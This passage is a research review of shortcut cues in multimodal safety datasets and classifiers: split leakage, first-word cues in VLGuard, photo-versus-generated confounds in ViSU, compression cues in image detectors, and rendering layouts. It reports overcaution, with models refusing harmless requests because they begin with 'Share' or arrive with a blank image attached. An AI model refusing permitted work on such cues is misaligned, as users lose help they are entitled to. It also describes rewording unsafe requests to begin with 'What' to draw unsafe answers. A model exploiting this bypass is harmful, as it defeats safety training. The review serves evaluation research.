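The same split inflated the probes' results. Recall in this table is the share of unsafe records that a probe caught when its threshold was set for about 5% false alarms. SmolVLM2-2.2B is a smaller open model that Zhang and colleagues tested alongside Qwen3-VL-8B.

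| Benchmark and model | Recall, split by wording | Recall, unseen images | AUROC, split by wording | AUROC, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat, Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% | 29.9% | 0.982 | 0.899 |
| MSSBench chat, SmolVLM2-2.2B | 88.9% | 40.3% | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| VSCBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% | 41.3% | 0.883 | 0.890 |
| VSCBench, SmolVLM2-2.2B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.814 | 0.876 |

On MSSBench chat, recall fell much further than AUROC. Recall at a strict threshold counts only the unsafe images that score above nearly all the safe ones, while AUROC also measures how well the probe ranks the rest. The changes were smaller on VSCBench, which had little overlap to remove, and this supports leakage as the main cause.

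The leakage also changed which method looked better. Zhang and colleagues compared the Qwen3-VL-8B probe with one trained on activations from a separate run in which the model received a written safety policy. On MSSBench chat, the ordinary probe had higher recall under the split by wording (88.0% vs. 76.1%), but the policy-based probe had higher recall on unseen images (55.8% vs. 29.9%).

### What the prompt-blind probes may have detected

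The AUROCs on unseen images in the table, from 0.8756 to 0.8990 before rounding, all come from prompt-blind probes, which use the average activation over an image's visual tokens. Both models process the image before the request, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the request cannot affect the visual tokens' activations. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the request with others of equal length, which left these activations exactly the same.

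The probes did far better than the colour grid, whose AUROC was about 0.59 on both benchmarks, so they must have used something that coarse colour doesn't capture. This could plausibly be the hazard itself, since only the photograph differs within each pair.

Results from models not trained on these labels also suggest that hazards can explain scores of this size. Barrios and Barrios only asked Qwen3.5-2B to judge each case, and it had an AUROC of 0.859 on MSSBench chat and 0.832 on VSCBench. It could not have learned from the labels which source was unsafe, but it had access to the request, and it is a different model from the two that Zhang and colleagues probed.

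The evidence that a probe detects real hazards is stronger on VSCBench, where neither audit found a strong file or colour cue. On MSSBench chat, a probe might also use the difference between COCO photographs and web images. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of this difference from that of real hazards.

### Moving a probe to another benchmark

A probe that learned to recognise danger in general from MSSBench chat should also work on VSCBench. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in both directions, using four layers of each model. AUROCs ranged from 0.528 to 0.671 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.478 to 0.564 for SmolVLM2-2.2B. When training and test images came from the same benchmark, the prompt-blind probes had reached 0.876 to 0.899 on unseen images.

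The threshold also failed to transfer. Probes trained on MSSBench chat with a 5% false-alarm target flagged between 55% and 79% of the safe VSCBench images. In the other direction, false alarms stayed between 1.7% and 13.6%. Resetting the threshold with safe images from the new benchmark brought false alarms back to about 5%, but average recall over the four layers was only 6.4% to 14.4%. Flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of the unsafe ones, so the probes had lost most of their ability to rank unsafe images above safe ones.

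Artefacts could cause this loss, because a colour or source cue that predicts the label in one benchmark may be irrelevant or reversed in another. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the loss pixel statistics explained, but their calculation mixed two performance measures, so they withdrew its conclusion and left the cause unresolved.

There are other possible causes. The benchmarks may contain different kinds of danger or define the boundary between safe and unsafe differently. Each also has a small training set (724 records for MSSBench chat under the split by wording), so a probe may learn features specific to that benchmark's hazards and miss those shared with other hazards. Performance can drop between datasets even when the label means the same thing, as Torralba and Efros found with car classifiers.

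The two benchmarks seem to share some signal of danger, since Qwen3.5-2B ranked cases well on both without training. The policy-based probes give more direct evidence. After training on a different benchmark, the Qwen3-VL-8B version had an AUROC of 0.725 on VSCBench and 0.817 on MSSBench chat. This probe used activations from the end of the prompt, where the model could combine the image, the request and the safety policy. The prompt-blind probes may therefore have transferred poorly partly because of which activations they used. Testing the artefact explanation would require two datasets with the same hazards and labelling rules but images from different sources.

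### The wording shortcut in VLGuard

The first word of a VLGuard request can also be a cue to its label. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of the safe training requests began with "what" and that only unsafe ones began with "share", although neither word makes a request safe or harmful.

To test whether a model had learned this pattern, they rewrote unsafe requests to begin with "What" and safe requests to begin with "Share". They ran the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, before and after fine-tuning on VLGuard mixed with ordinary training data.

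| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answers, original request | Unsafe answers, "What" | Refusals of safe requests, original | Refusals of safe requests, "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| Trained by unlearning (RMU) | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |

The "Share" result is the clearest evidence that the fine-tuned model used the cue. Rewriting safe requests to begin with "Share" raised its refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%. The original model's refusal rate did not change, so the fine-tuned model must have learned to refuse these requests during fine-tuning.

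For the "What" result, Chen and colleagues made three rewrites of each unsafe request and counted a success if any of them produced an unsafe answer, which makes success more likely whatever the first word is. With one rewrite, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 24.66% of the requests. Paraphrases that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective, so rewording alone does not explain the increase. In another check, replacing "What" with a blank placeholder raised the probability of refusal, while replacing "Share" lowered it.

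The last row of the table shows one attempt to avoid the shortcut. RMU, an unlearning method, pushes the model's internal representations of unsafe inputs towards random values instead of training it to give a standard refusal. With RMU, the first word of a request had much less effect, but the model gave irrelevant answers to 93.96% of the original unsafe requests and refused only 4.75%. Because RMU changes the training objective and not VLGuard's wording, the comparison does not show what would happen if the safe and unsafe requests had the same opening words.

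VLGuard's wording cue could matter most when a safe and an unsafe request share an image, which is the case for 558 of the 1,000 unsafe records in the test set. Colour and source cues cannot separate two records with the same image, but the first word of the request might.

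## Datasets that mix photographs with AI-generated images

In MSSBench chat, the safe and unsafe photographs come from different sources. Some other safety datasets differ more sharply between classes, with photographs as the safe images and AI-generated pictures as the unsafe ones. Researchers build datasets this way because ethical and practical obstacles prevent them from collecting real unsafe images in large numbers. This confounds image source with harm. A system that only detects generated images would label the whole dataset correctly, but elsewhere it would flag a generated picture of a birthday cake and pass a photograph of a stabbing.

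### Which images are real in ViSU and ViSUv2

ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) uses photographs for all its safe images and AI-generated pictures for all its unsafe ones. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi et al., 2023) introduced it to make the contrastive encoder CLIP less responsive to sexual, violent and other inappropriate content. The dataset contains 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe image, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe images and captions come from COCO. A fine-tuned Llama 2 language model rewrote each caption to add content from one of 20 unsafe categories, and an image generator trained on such content then produced the unsafe image from the new caption.

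Because each unsafe caption is a rewrite of a safe one, the two images in a quadruplet should show similar scenes. This reduces differences in subject matter between the classes, but not the difference in origin. Training uses the pairs to move the representation of each unsafe image towards that of its safe partner. One term of the training loss is

−(1/N) Σ cos(V(vᵢ*), V₀(vᵢ)),

where vᵢ is the photograph, vᵢ* is the generated image, V is the image encoder in training, V₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and cos measures how similar two representations are. The encoder could lower this loss by recognising the harm in vᵢ*, or by recognising that vᵢ* is generated. *SafeR-CLIP*, a later method, uses the same quadruplets, *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) explains, so its training data have the same ambiguity.

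ViSU's successor, ViSUv2, removes part of the confound. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) built it from 195,000 photographs in COCO and Flickr30k, a similar collection, and generated one counterpart for each. They again labelled all the photographs safe, but no longer assumed that every generated image was unsafe. They labelled a generated image unsafe if either of two existing classifiers flagged it: NudeNet, which detects nudity, or Q16, which covers a broader range of disturbing content. About 61% of the generated images were flagged. The other 39% were harmless, for instance because a caption about fraud had produced an ordinary office scene.

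The same two classifiers flagged only 70.8% of the images that ViSU labels unsafe, and GPT-4 flagged 83.3%. So some of ViSU's labels seem to indicate only that an image is AI-generated.

ViSUv2 still has no unsafe photographs, so the rule "photograph means safe" never fails. Among the generated images, the generator may be a second source cue. Poppi and colleagues used a version of FLUX when a language model classified a caption as implying nudity, and a version of Stable Diffusion XL otherwise. NudeNet probably flagged a larger share of the FLUX images, in which case recognising the generator would help to predict the label. The paper does not break down the labels by generator.

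### Evidence from unsafe photographs

In an ablation, Poppi and colleagues retrained the encoder with every generated item labelled unsafe. Given an unsafe caption, this version retrieved a harmful image from the ViSUv2 test set 14.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the version trained on the checked labels. Labelling by origin evidently made the encoder worse, but the ablation doesn't show whether either version relied on traces of generation. Poppi and colleagues also did not test how well a detector of generated images would predict their labels, and they report no separate results for harmless generated images.

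In ViSU's version of the retrieval test, the encoder retrieves from a mix of photographs, which are all safe, and generated images, which are all labelled unsafe. An encoder could get a perfect score just by never retrieving a generated image.

Tests on unsafe photographs don't have this problem. In one such test, Poppi and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder and asked the model to describe 1,000 unsafe photographs from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that at least one of two language models classified as harmful.

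| Image encoder in LLaVA | NudeNet photographs | Photographs from NSFW web links | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.6% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Safe-CLIP, trained on ViSU | 14.6% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldCLIP, trained on ViSUv2 | 12.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

An encoder that had learned only to redirect generated images would have left these descriptions unchanged. The large reductions are good evidence that both encoders learned something that applies to photographs too. They may not have learned only to recognise harm, because they are also somewhat worse at recognising ordinary things. On Food-101, a test of naming dishes, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5% with ShieldCLIP and 74.8% with Safe-CLIP.

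These results also don't rule out that traces of generation play a part. An encoder could respond both to harm and to whether an image was generated, and would then treat harmless generated images as unsafe. ViSUv2 contains about 77,000 such images, so its builders could test this directly.

### UnsafeBench, with both classes in both sources

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the confound between origin and label by including both safe and unsafe images of each origin. The researchers used the same 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of images that people made with generators such as Stable Diffusion. The keywords cover 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's policy for its DALL·E image generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics,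 health and spam. Two of the researchers labelled each image independently, and a third labelled it if they disagreed. After they removed images they could not judge, 10,146 remained.

The table below compares the three datasets, counting each image as often as it appears. The last column gives the AUROC of a score that is 1 for generated images and 0 for all others, calculated from the counts with ties worth half.

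| Dataset | Safe, real | Unsafe, real | Safe, generated | Unsafe, generated | AUROC of "generated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 165,000 | 0 | 0 | 165,000 | 1.00 |
| ViSUv2 | 195,000 | 0 | 77,000 | 118,000 | 0.86 |
| UnsafeBench | 3,228 | 1,832 | 2,870 | 2,216 | 0.54 |

In UnsafeBench, knowing whether an image is real or AI-generated barely helps predict its label. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether a classifier recognises the same kind of harm equally well in real and generated images.

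Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). A dash means the classifier does not cover the category.

| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
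| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

Some classifiers do better on real images and others on generated ones, and training data explain some of this difference. Q16, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained only on real images and did worse on the generated ones here, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. But in the shocking category, Q16 scored 0.836 on generated images and only 0.630 on real ones, so training source doesn't explain every gap. Some of the gaps may also arise because F1 tends to rise with the share of unsafe images, which differs between the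 two sources.

Qu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on generated images to differences in quality, style and layout. The Lexica images were noisier and more complex by simple measurements. When the researchers grouped the images that classifiers got wrong, two features stood out among the generated ones: an artistic style, as in a painting of a nude, and a grid of small pictures within one image.

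The researchers tested both features, painting style and grid layout, on unsafe photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. After they discarded sets in which the content had changed, 17 photographs and 153 variants remained. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid finer. This supports the explanation, though the sample is small. Accuracy could also only fall, because the classifiers had labelled every original photograph correctly, and a finer grid makes the harmful content smaller.

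Training on both photographs and AI-generated images may narrow the gap in a classifier's performance between them. Qu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output using 80% of UnsafeBench, which contains both kinds of image. Across six test datasets, its F1 was 0.768 on real images and 0.782 on generated ones. A combination of Q16 and NudeNet, which flagged an image if either did, scored 0.840 on real images and 0.600 on generated ones. The two systems differ in other ways besides their training images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

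### What file differences did to detectors of generated images

No one appears to have measured how much a harm classifier trained on ViSU relies on an image's origin. The closest measurements come from research on detecting generated images, where datasets have had a similar fault for years. GenImage, a large benchmark for this task, takes its photographs from ImageNet, and they are JPEG files of many sizes. Its generated images are uncompressed PNG files of four sizes, from 128 by 128 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, depending on the generator.

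Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether detectors had learned these differences. They trained a separate ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on each generator's images. When they compressed the generated test images, even lightly, the detectors classified many of them as real. That alone doesn't prove the detectors relied on compression, because compression can also destroy traces of generation.

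They therefore ran the detector trained on Midjourney images on uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces to destroy. It correctly classified 80.45% of them as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, which is barely visible, this rose to 94.84%, and at quality 60 it reached 100%. Compression alone made the detector more likely to classify a photograph as real, so the detector was using compression as a cue.

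Grommelt and colleagues removed the difference by keeping only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 and compressing the generated training images to the same quality. They matched size in a further experiment with the three generators that produce 512 by 512 pixel images. They chose photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels, took equal numbers of real and generated images from each ImageNet class, and cropped everything to 450 pixels before shrinking it to the detector's input size. Swin-T, in the last row of the table, is a more recent kind of image classifier. All figures are accuracies averaged over the test generators, and chance is 50%.

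| Detector and test | Original training data | Matched training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, test images at JPEG quality 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| ResNet50, test images at JPEG quality 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| ResNet50, test images at JPEG quality 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |
| ResNet50, compression and size matched | 71.68% | 82.74% |
| Swin-T, compression and size matched | 74.09% | 85.83% |

The results in the last two rows improved even though matching cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers also compressed the generated test images for the matched detectors, which had never received uncompressed ones.

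Without the size cue, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images became about 7 percentage points less accurate on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The earlier detectors had apparently benefited from the shared size, so the original benchmark had overstated how well they worked on a new generator. Removing a shortcut can therefore lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still works, while raising it on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

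Saving every image once more at the same quality does not fully match compression, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated images only once, and a detector can learn that difference. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a related problem in a dataset with WebP photographs and JPEG generated images. After conversion to WebP, only the generated images still carried the grid of an earlier JPEG compression, so saving everything as JPEG could have created a new cue. *Defake-o3* (2026) converted all images to high-quality JPEG and also matched the two classes on an automatic score of aesthetic quality, because very attractive pictures were more likely to be generated.

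### Reversing the cue

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately created the fault to isolate the effect of compression. They trained a classifier on CLIP's output three times with the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, changing only which images they compressed. They then measured how much compressing a test image changed the classifier's probability of "generated" (the score shift).

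| Training data | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only the real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Only the generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 |

When only the real training images were compressed, compressing a test image of either kind pushed the detector's prediction towards "real". When only the generated training images were compressed, it pushed the prediction towards "generated", so the cue's direction came entirely from the training data. With random compression in training, the shifts were small and went in opposite directions for real and generated test images, as expected if compression hides useful evidence and makes the detector less certain about both classes.

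An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and measures only accuracy, would not have shown this difference. Ricker and colleagues found that the two biased detectors had very similar accuracy on such a test.

### What uniform re-encoding fixed

Some detectors have no training stage in which to learn the cue. They score each image with a frozen model and assume that generated images will fall on one side of a threshold. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) audits two such scores on 1,500 GenImage images, 800 real and 700 from seven generators. One measures how closely Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds pictures, reproduces an image. The other measures how much an image's representation in the encoder DINOv2 changes when noise is added to the pixels.

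One version of the reconstruction score seemed to detect generated images better after compression. Its AUROC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 after JPEG compression at quality 50. Zhou and Wang suspected that the difference in file format caused the rise, so they saved every image as JPEG at quality 95 and repeated the test. The rise shrank by half, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from a single generator, BigGAN, whose small images respond unusually to compression.

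When the images were not compressed further, re-encoding changed the overall AUROCs by at most 0.010. It also did not correct the noise score's worst failure, which was to rank images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as more real than photographs. The noise score's AUROC for that generator was 0.408 before re-encoding and 0.400 afterwards. In this audit, the format difference had mainly distorted conclusions about robustness, and the detectors' other weaknesses had different causes.

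Re-encoding had little effect on the overall scores, but it could matter more for a trained classifier, which can learn to use the JPEG format as a sign that an image is real. The audit also used only 100 images per generator, and uniform re-encoding did not change the images' original sizes or remove the effects of the photographs' earlier compression.

### Why a harm dataset needs different matching

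The figures for detectors of generated images can't serve as estimates for harm classifiers. A detector has to rely on faint traces, because photographs and generated images can look the same to a person. Ricker and colleagues contrast this with object recognition, where a well-trained model should still recognise a cow after the image is compressed. A harm classifier is closer to an object recogniser, so it may rely on such traces much less, or not at all.

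Detectors of AI-generated images and harm classifiers need different controls. Image size and compression are shortcuts for both, but traces of generation are a shortcut only for a harm classifier, because a detector is supposed to find them. If all of ViSU's images had the same size and compression history, a good detector could still tell the classes apart by those traces.

Detector research increasingly uses real and generated images with the same content. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes methods that make the generated training images from real photographs, for example by passing each photograph through a generator's autoencoder. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) explains that if the real and generated images show different things, a detector can learn to recognise the objects instead of the images' origin.

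In a harm dataset, the harmful and harmless images should differ in content but have the same origin. Its builders could generate harmless images with the same generator and settings as the harmful ones, or edit safe images into unsafe ones and process both identically. If they can obtain unsafe photographs lawfully and ethically, as Qu and colleagues did, they can also include both photographs and generated images in each class. ViSUv2 partly does this by including harmless generated images, but these are by-products of unsafe captions, and the automatic image labels agreed with the majority of human annotators only 81% of the time on a sample of 1,000 generated pairs.

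## Canvas, font and layout in rendered images

Some safety datasets contain images made by a script that renders a written request as a picture, usually to test whether a model that refuses the typed request will also refuse the rendered one. The script sets the font, layout and canvas, and any of these can reveal the label.

### How a drawing script can reveal the label

The cue is most obvious when a script renders the harmful requests as images and the harmless images are ordinary photographs. This is a source confound like the one in ViSU, and it is a particular risk for detectors trained on rendered attack images.

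Even when the same script draws both classes, image height can reveal the label. Many scripts fix the canvas width and let the height grow with the text, so if the harmful requests are longer, their images are taller.

Suppose every harmful prompt has 30 words and every harmless one has 12. A script renders them at six words per line on a canvas 768 pixels wide. Each line is 32 pixels high, and the margins add 64 pixels in total. The harmful prompts fill five lines and the harmless ones two, so their images are 224 and 128 pixels high. The rule "taller than 176 pixels means harmful" labels every image correctly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, where one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, the images become 168 and 96 tokens.

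Ink coverage, the share of the canvas that the letters cover, also differs between harmful and harmless images. If an average word has 400 dark pixels, the letters cover 12,000 of 172,032 pixels (7.0%) in a harmful image and 4,800 of 98,304 (4.9%) in a harmless one.

| Invented dataset | Canvas, harmful | Canvas, harmless | Ink, harmful | Ink, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height follows the text | 768 × 224 | 768 × 128 | 7.0% | 4.9% |
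| Fixed canvas | 768 × 768 | 768 × 768 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Fixed canvas, 30 words in both classes | 768 × 768 | 768 × 768 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A fixed canvas removes the height cue and gives every image 576 tokens. But it increases the ratio of ink coverage between harmful and harmless images from 1.4 to 2.5, because the short prompts no longer sit on a smaller canvas. Average brightness is enough to separate the classes. Enlarging the short prompts to fill the canvas would only replace this cue with letter size.

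Harmful and harmless prompts of matching length produce images with similar amounts of ink. Dataset builders can write a harmless counterpart of about 30 words for each harmful prompt. They should compare the number of characters and lines as well as words, since long words need more ink and can push the text onto an extra line. Padding the short prompts with a stock sentence is a poor substitute, because a classifier could learn to recognise that sentence.

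If the dataset uses several fonts, the builders can choose one for each pair and use it for both the harmful and the harmless prompt. With 100 pairs and four fonts, each font can have 25 pairs, so it appears in 25 harmful and 25 harmless images, and knowing the font doesn't help predict the label. If they chose a font separately for each image, one font might by chance end up with 30 harmful images and 20 harmless ones.

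### The same programs drawn at different widths

Malware researchers have measured how much a trained classifier can depend on the canvas. A common way to identify malicious programs is to turn them into images, drawing each byte as a shade of grey and wrapping the bytes into rows of a fixed width. As with the text in the example, a longer program gives a taller image. The classifier names the program's family, a group of variants derived from the same code. The row width is arbitrary, and changing it moves the row breaks without changing any byte.

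Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, tested whether accuracy depends on image width. The Dumpware10 collection provides the same programs at four widths. Larson and Leach trained a separate ResNet50 on each version and tested it on all four, using the same 861 test programs each time. They also rendered the programs in a second collection, MOTIF, at five widths. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to a classifier.

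| Collection | Tested on the training width | Tested on other widths | Trained on all widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpware10 | 96.8% | 76.3% | 98.2–98.5% |
| MOTIF | 63.8% | 30.7% | 64.9–65.9% |

The worst combination of widths on Dumpware10 gave 57.1%. Transfer was best between versions with similar widths, which suggests the networks had learned patterns that depend on how bytes in neighbouring rows line up.

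Three of the Dumpware10 versions each used a single image width (224, 300 or 4,096), so width could not be a shortcut for predicting the family. In the fourth version, and in two of the five MOTIF versions, width depended on file size, which may differ between families. But accuracy also fell when a network trained at one fixed width was tested at another. The Dumpware10 network trained at 4,096 scored no more than about 73% on the two narrower versions. A classifier's features can therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary drawing choice, even when that choice has nothing to do with the label.

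Training on all the widths together removed the loss and gave slightly higher accuracy than each specialised model achieved on its own width. Larson and Leach tested the combined model only on widths it had trained on, so its accuracy on a new width is unknown. The remedy also requires every class to appear at every width. If a safety dataset had harmful prompts on wide canvases and harmless prompts on narrow ones, mixing the widths in training would create a shortcut.

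Rendering can also turn different files into the same image. Repeated files had been removed from MalNet-Tiny, a collection of Android programs, but Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of its test images were still pixel-identical to a training image. This can happen when two programs differ only in something the image leaves out, such as a signing certificate. In another collection, MaleX, 17,317 images belonged to groups of identical images that contained both malicious and harmless programs, so no image classifier could label them all correctly.

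Prompts with different source texts can render as identical images, for example when two requests differ only by a trailing space. Making an image-disjoint split of such a dataset requires comparing decoded pixels, because comparing files or source texts would miss these duplicates.

### How font and size affect reading

Rendering settings also affect how well a vision-language model can read the words. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared typed questions with the same questions rendered as images. The default was 16-point Arial on a canvas 800 pixels wide, with a height that adjusted to fit the text. Rendering the questions this way lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 76.0% to 68.5%.

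They then varied the font size from 9 to 64 points on two models. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and generally best at 32 to 48. At 64 points it levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because large text wraps onto more lines. Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar results, but a handwriting font, Brush Script, reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU further, to 64.5%. Changing the width and margins also affected accuracy, but typed text kept its advantage.

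The finished benchmark has 1,500 questions. Some models' scores fell much more than others' when they read from an image. GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. One open model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, lost 3.1 percentage points overall, but 7.7 with 9-point text and 9.2 with the handwriting font. It lost almost nothing with large or standard type.

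Misreading seems to explain much of the accuracy lost when questions are shown as images. Liu and colleagues transcribed the images with a separate text-recognition program and gave the transcripts to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's accuracy was 59.1% with the original typed questions, 52.3% with the images and 56.0% with the transcripts. They attribute the remaining gap between transcripts and typed questions partly to differences in how models process typed and drawn text, but transcription errors could also contribute.

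These were ordinary questions unrelated to safety, but legibility would also matter in a safety test. If the harmful prompts were in small or decorative type, a model might misread them and comply with part of a request or answer a different one, which could lower its score. A classifier trained on the same dataset could learn to treat decorative type as a sign of harm, which could raise its score.

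### Refusals with a blank canvas attached

Even an empty canvas can change a model's response. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that tested the probes) sent models the same requests with and without a blank white image. Within each condition, they attached the same file to every request, so the image held no information about any particular request. They added no safety filter.

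The main experiment used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The first contained neutral instructions. The second came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound harmful. The third came from JailbreakBench and covered the same topics as that benchmark's harmful requests. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each response was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates without and with the blank image for the four commercially hosted models.

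| Hosted model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

The canvas made three of the four models refuse many more borderline requests. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant change on borderline or neutral requests. The canvas had little effect on neutral requests, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

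Zhang and colleagues found that their borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because they had used the first 100 requests in OR-Bench's file, which is sorted by topic. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of ten topics. Refusals rose by 52.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.3 for GPT-4o mini, slightly more than before. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite they rose by 34.7 points, well above the earlier 23.

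An effect this large could badly distort a dataset in which only the harmful requests come with an image. Suppose someone gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 two equivalent groups of borderline requests, one with the canvas and one without, and scores each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0. If ties count as half, the AUROC for separating the groups would be 0.5 + (0.63 − 0.12)/2 = 0.755, even though every request is harmless.

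The seven open models gave more varied results on the borderline requests.

| Open model | Refusals without an image | Refusals with a blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% | 80% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 4% | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 2% |

Only the change for Qwen3-VL-8B remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers chose this model for further experiments because its effect was large. Choosing a model this way can exaggerate the result, but the increase was 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate runs.

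The researchers also ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own server, where no provider could have added a hidden filter. The model's weights must therefore be enough to produce the effect, though a provider's software might still contribute to it in the hosted models. As a partial check, they compared Gemma 3 12B on their server with the same model on a commercial host, and its refusal rates differed by at most three points. This is weak evidence about models with larger effects, because the canvas had only a small effect on Gemma.

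### A larger canvas, or just a longer input?

A larger canvas gives Qwen3-VL-8B more visual tokens, so the model might refuse more simply because its input is longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by padding each borderline request with a repeated neutral sentence until the text had about as many extra tokens as a canvas adds. They used the same 100 requests in every condition.

| Extra tokens | Size of blank canvas | Refusals with padded text | Refusals with canvas |
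|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54% | 54% |
| About 64 | 256 × 256 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 512 × 512 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 1,536 × 1,536 | 54% | 86% |

Padding never raised refusals above the 54% baseline, and even the longest text had no net effect. The canvas of equal token length raised refusals by 32 points, so input length can't explain the result. The same trend appeared with white, grey and black canvases in four sizes. The smallest raised refusals by 20 to 23 points and the largest by 35 to 39.

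Most of the increase came from attaching an image, and size added less. If one class in a dataset had the smallest canvas and the other the largest, using refusals to predict the class of otherwise equivalent requests would give an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.86 − 0.73)/2 = 0.565. Those two canvases differ in area by a factor of 36. In the example with 30-word and 12-word prompts, the factor is only 1.75, so canvas size would probably affect this model's refusals much less. A classifier trained on that dataset could still label every image correctly from its height.

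The experiment doesn't show which property of a larger canvas matters, because the number of visual tokens and the position codes change together. Separating their effects would require access to the model's internals.

### Colour, printed words and instructions

In some of the hosted models, refusals also depended on what the irrelevant image looked like. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Colour made little difference on Qwen3-VL-8B.

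Printed words had a larger effect. One image contained only a typed caption about a mountain landscape, unrelated to any request. Compared with a blank canvas of the same size, it raised refusals by 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 1 for GPT-4o mini. The first two models responded similarly to three captions and to three line drawings, so the effect doesn't come from one unusual picture. Heavy JPEG compression of the caption image barely changed the results.

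A model may refuse a harmless request more often when it comes with a picture of text than with a blank canvas, whatever the text says. Comparing rendered harmful requests with blank images would therefore mix the effect of the harmful words with the effect of having any text. Using rendered harmless text as the control avoids this.

Some extra caution may be justified when an image is attached. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users might attach images more often in sensitive situations, which their experiments could not measure. But they argue that a sensible policy based on attachment would treat all uninformative images alike, whatever their colour or size. This argument is convincing for the black and the white canvas but weaker for the caption, because attackers do put harmful requests into pictures of text, and safety training may have made models more cautious about such pictures.

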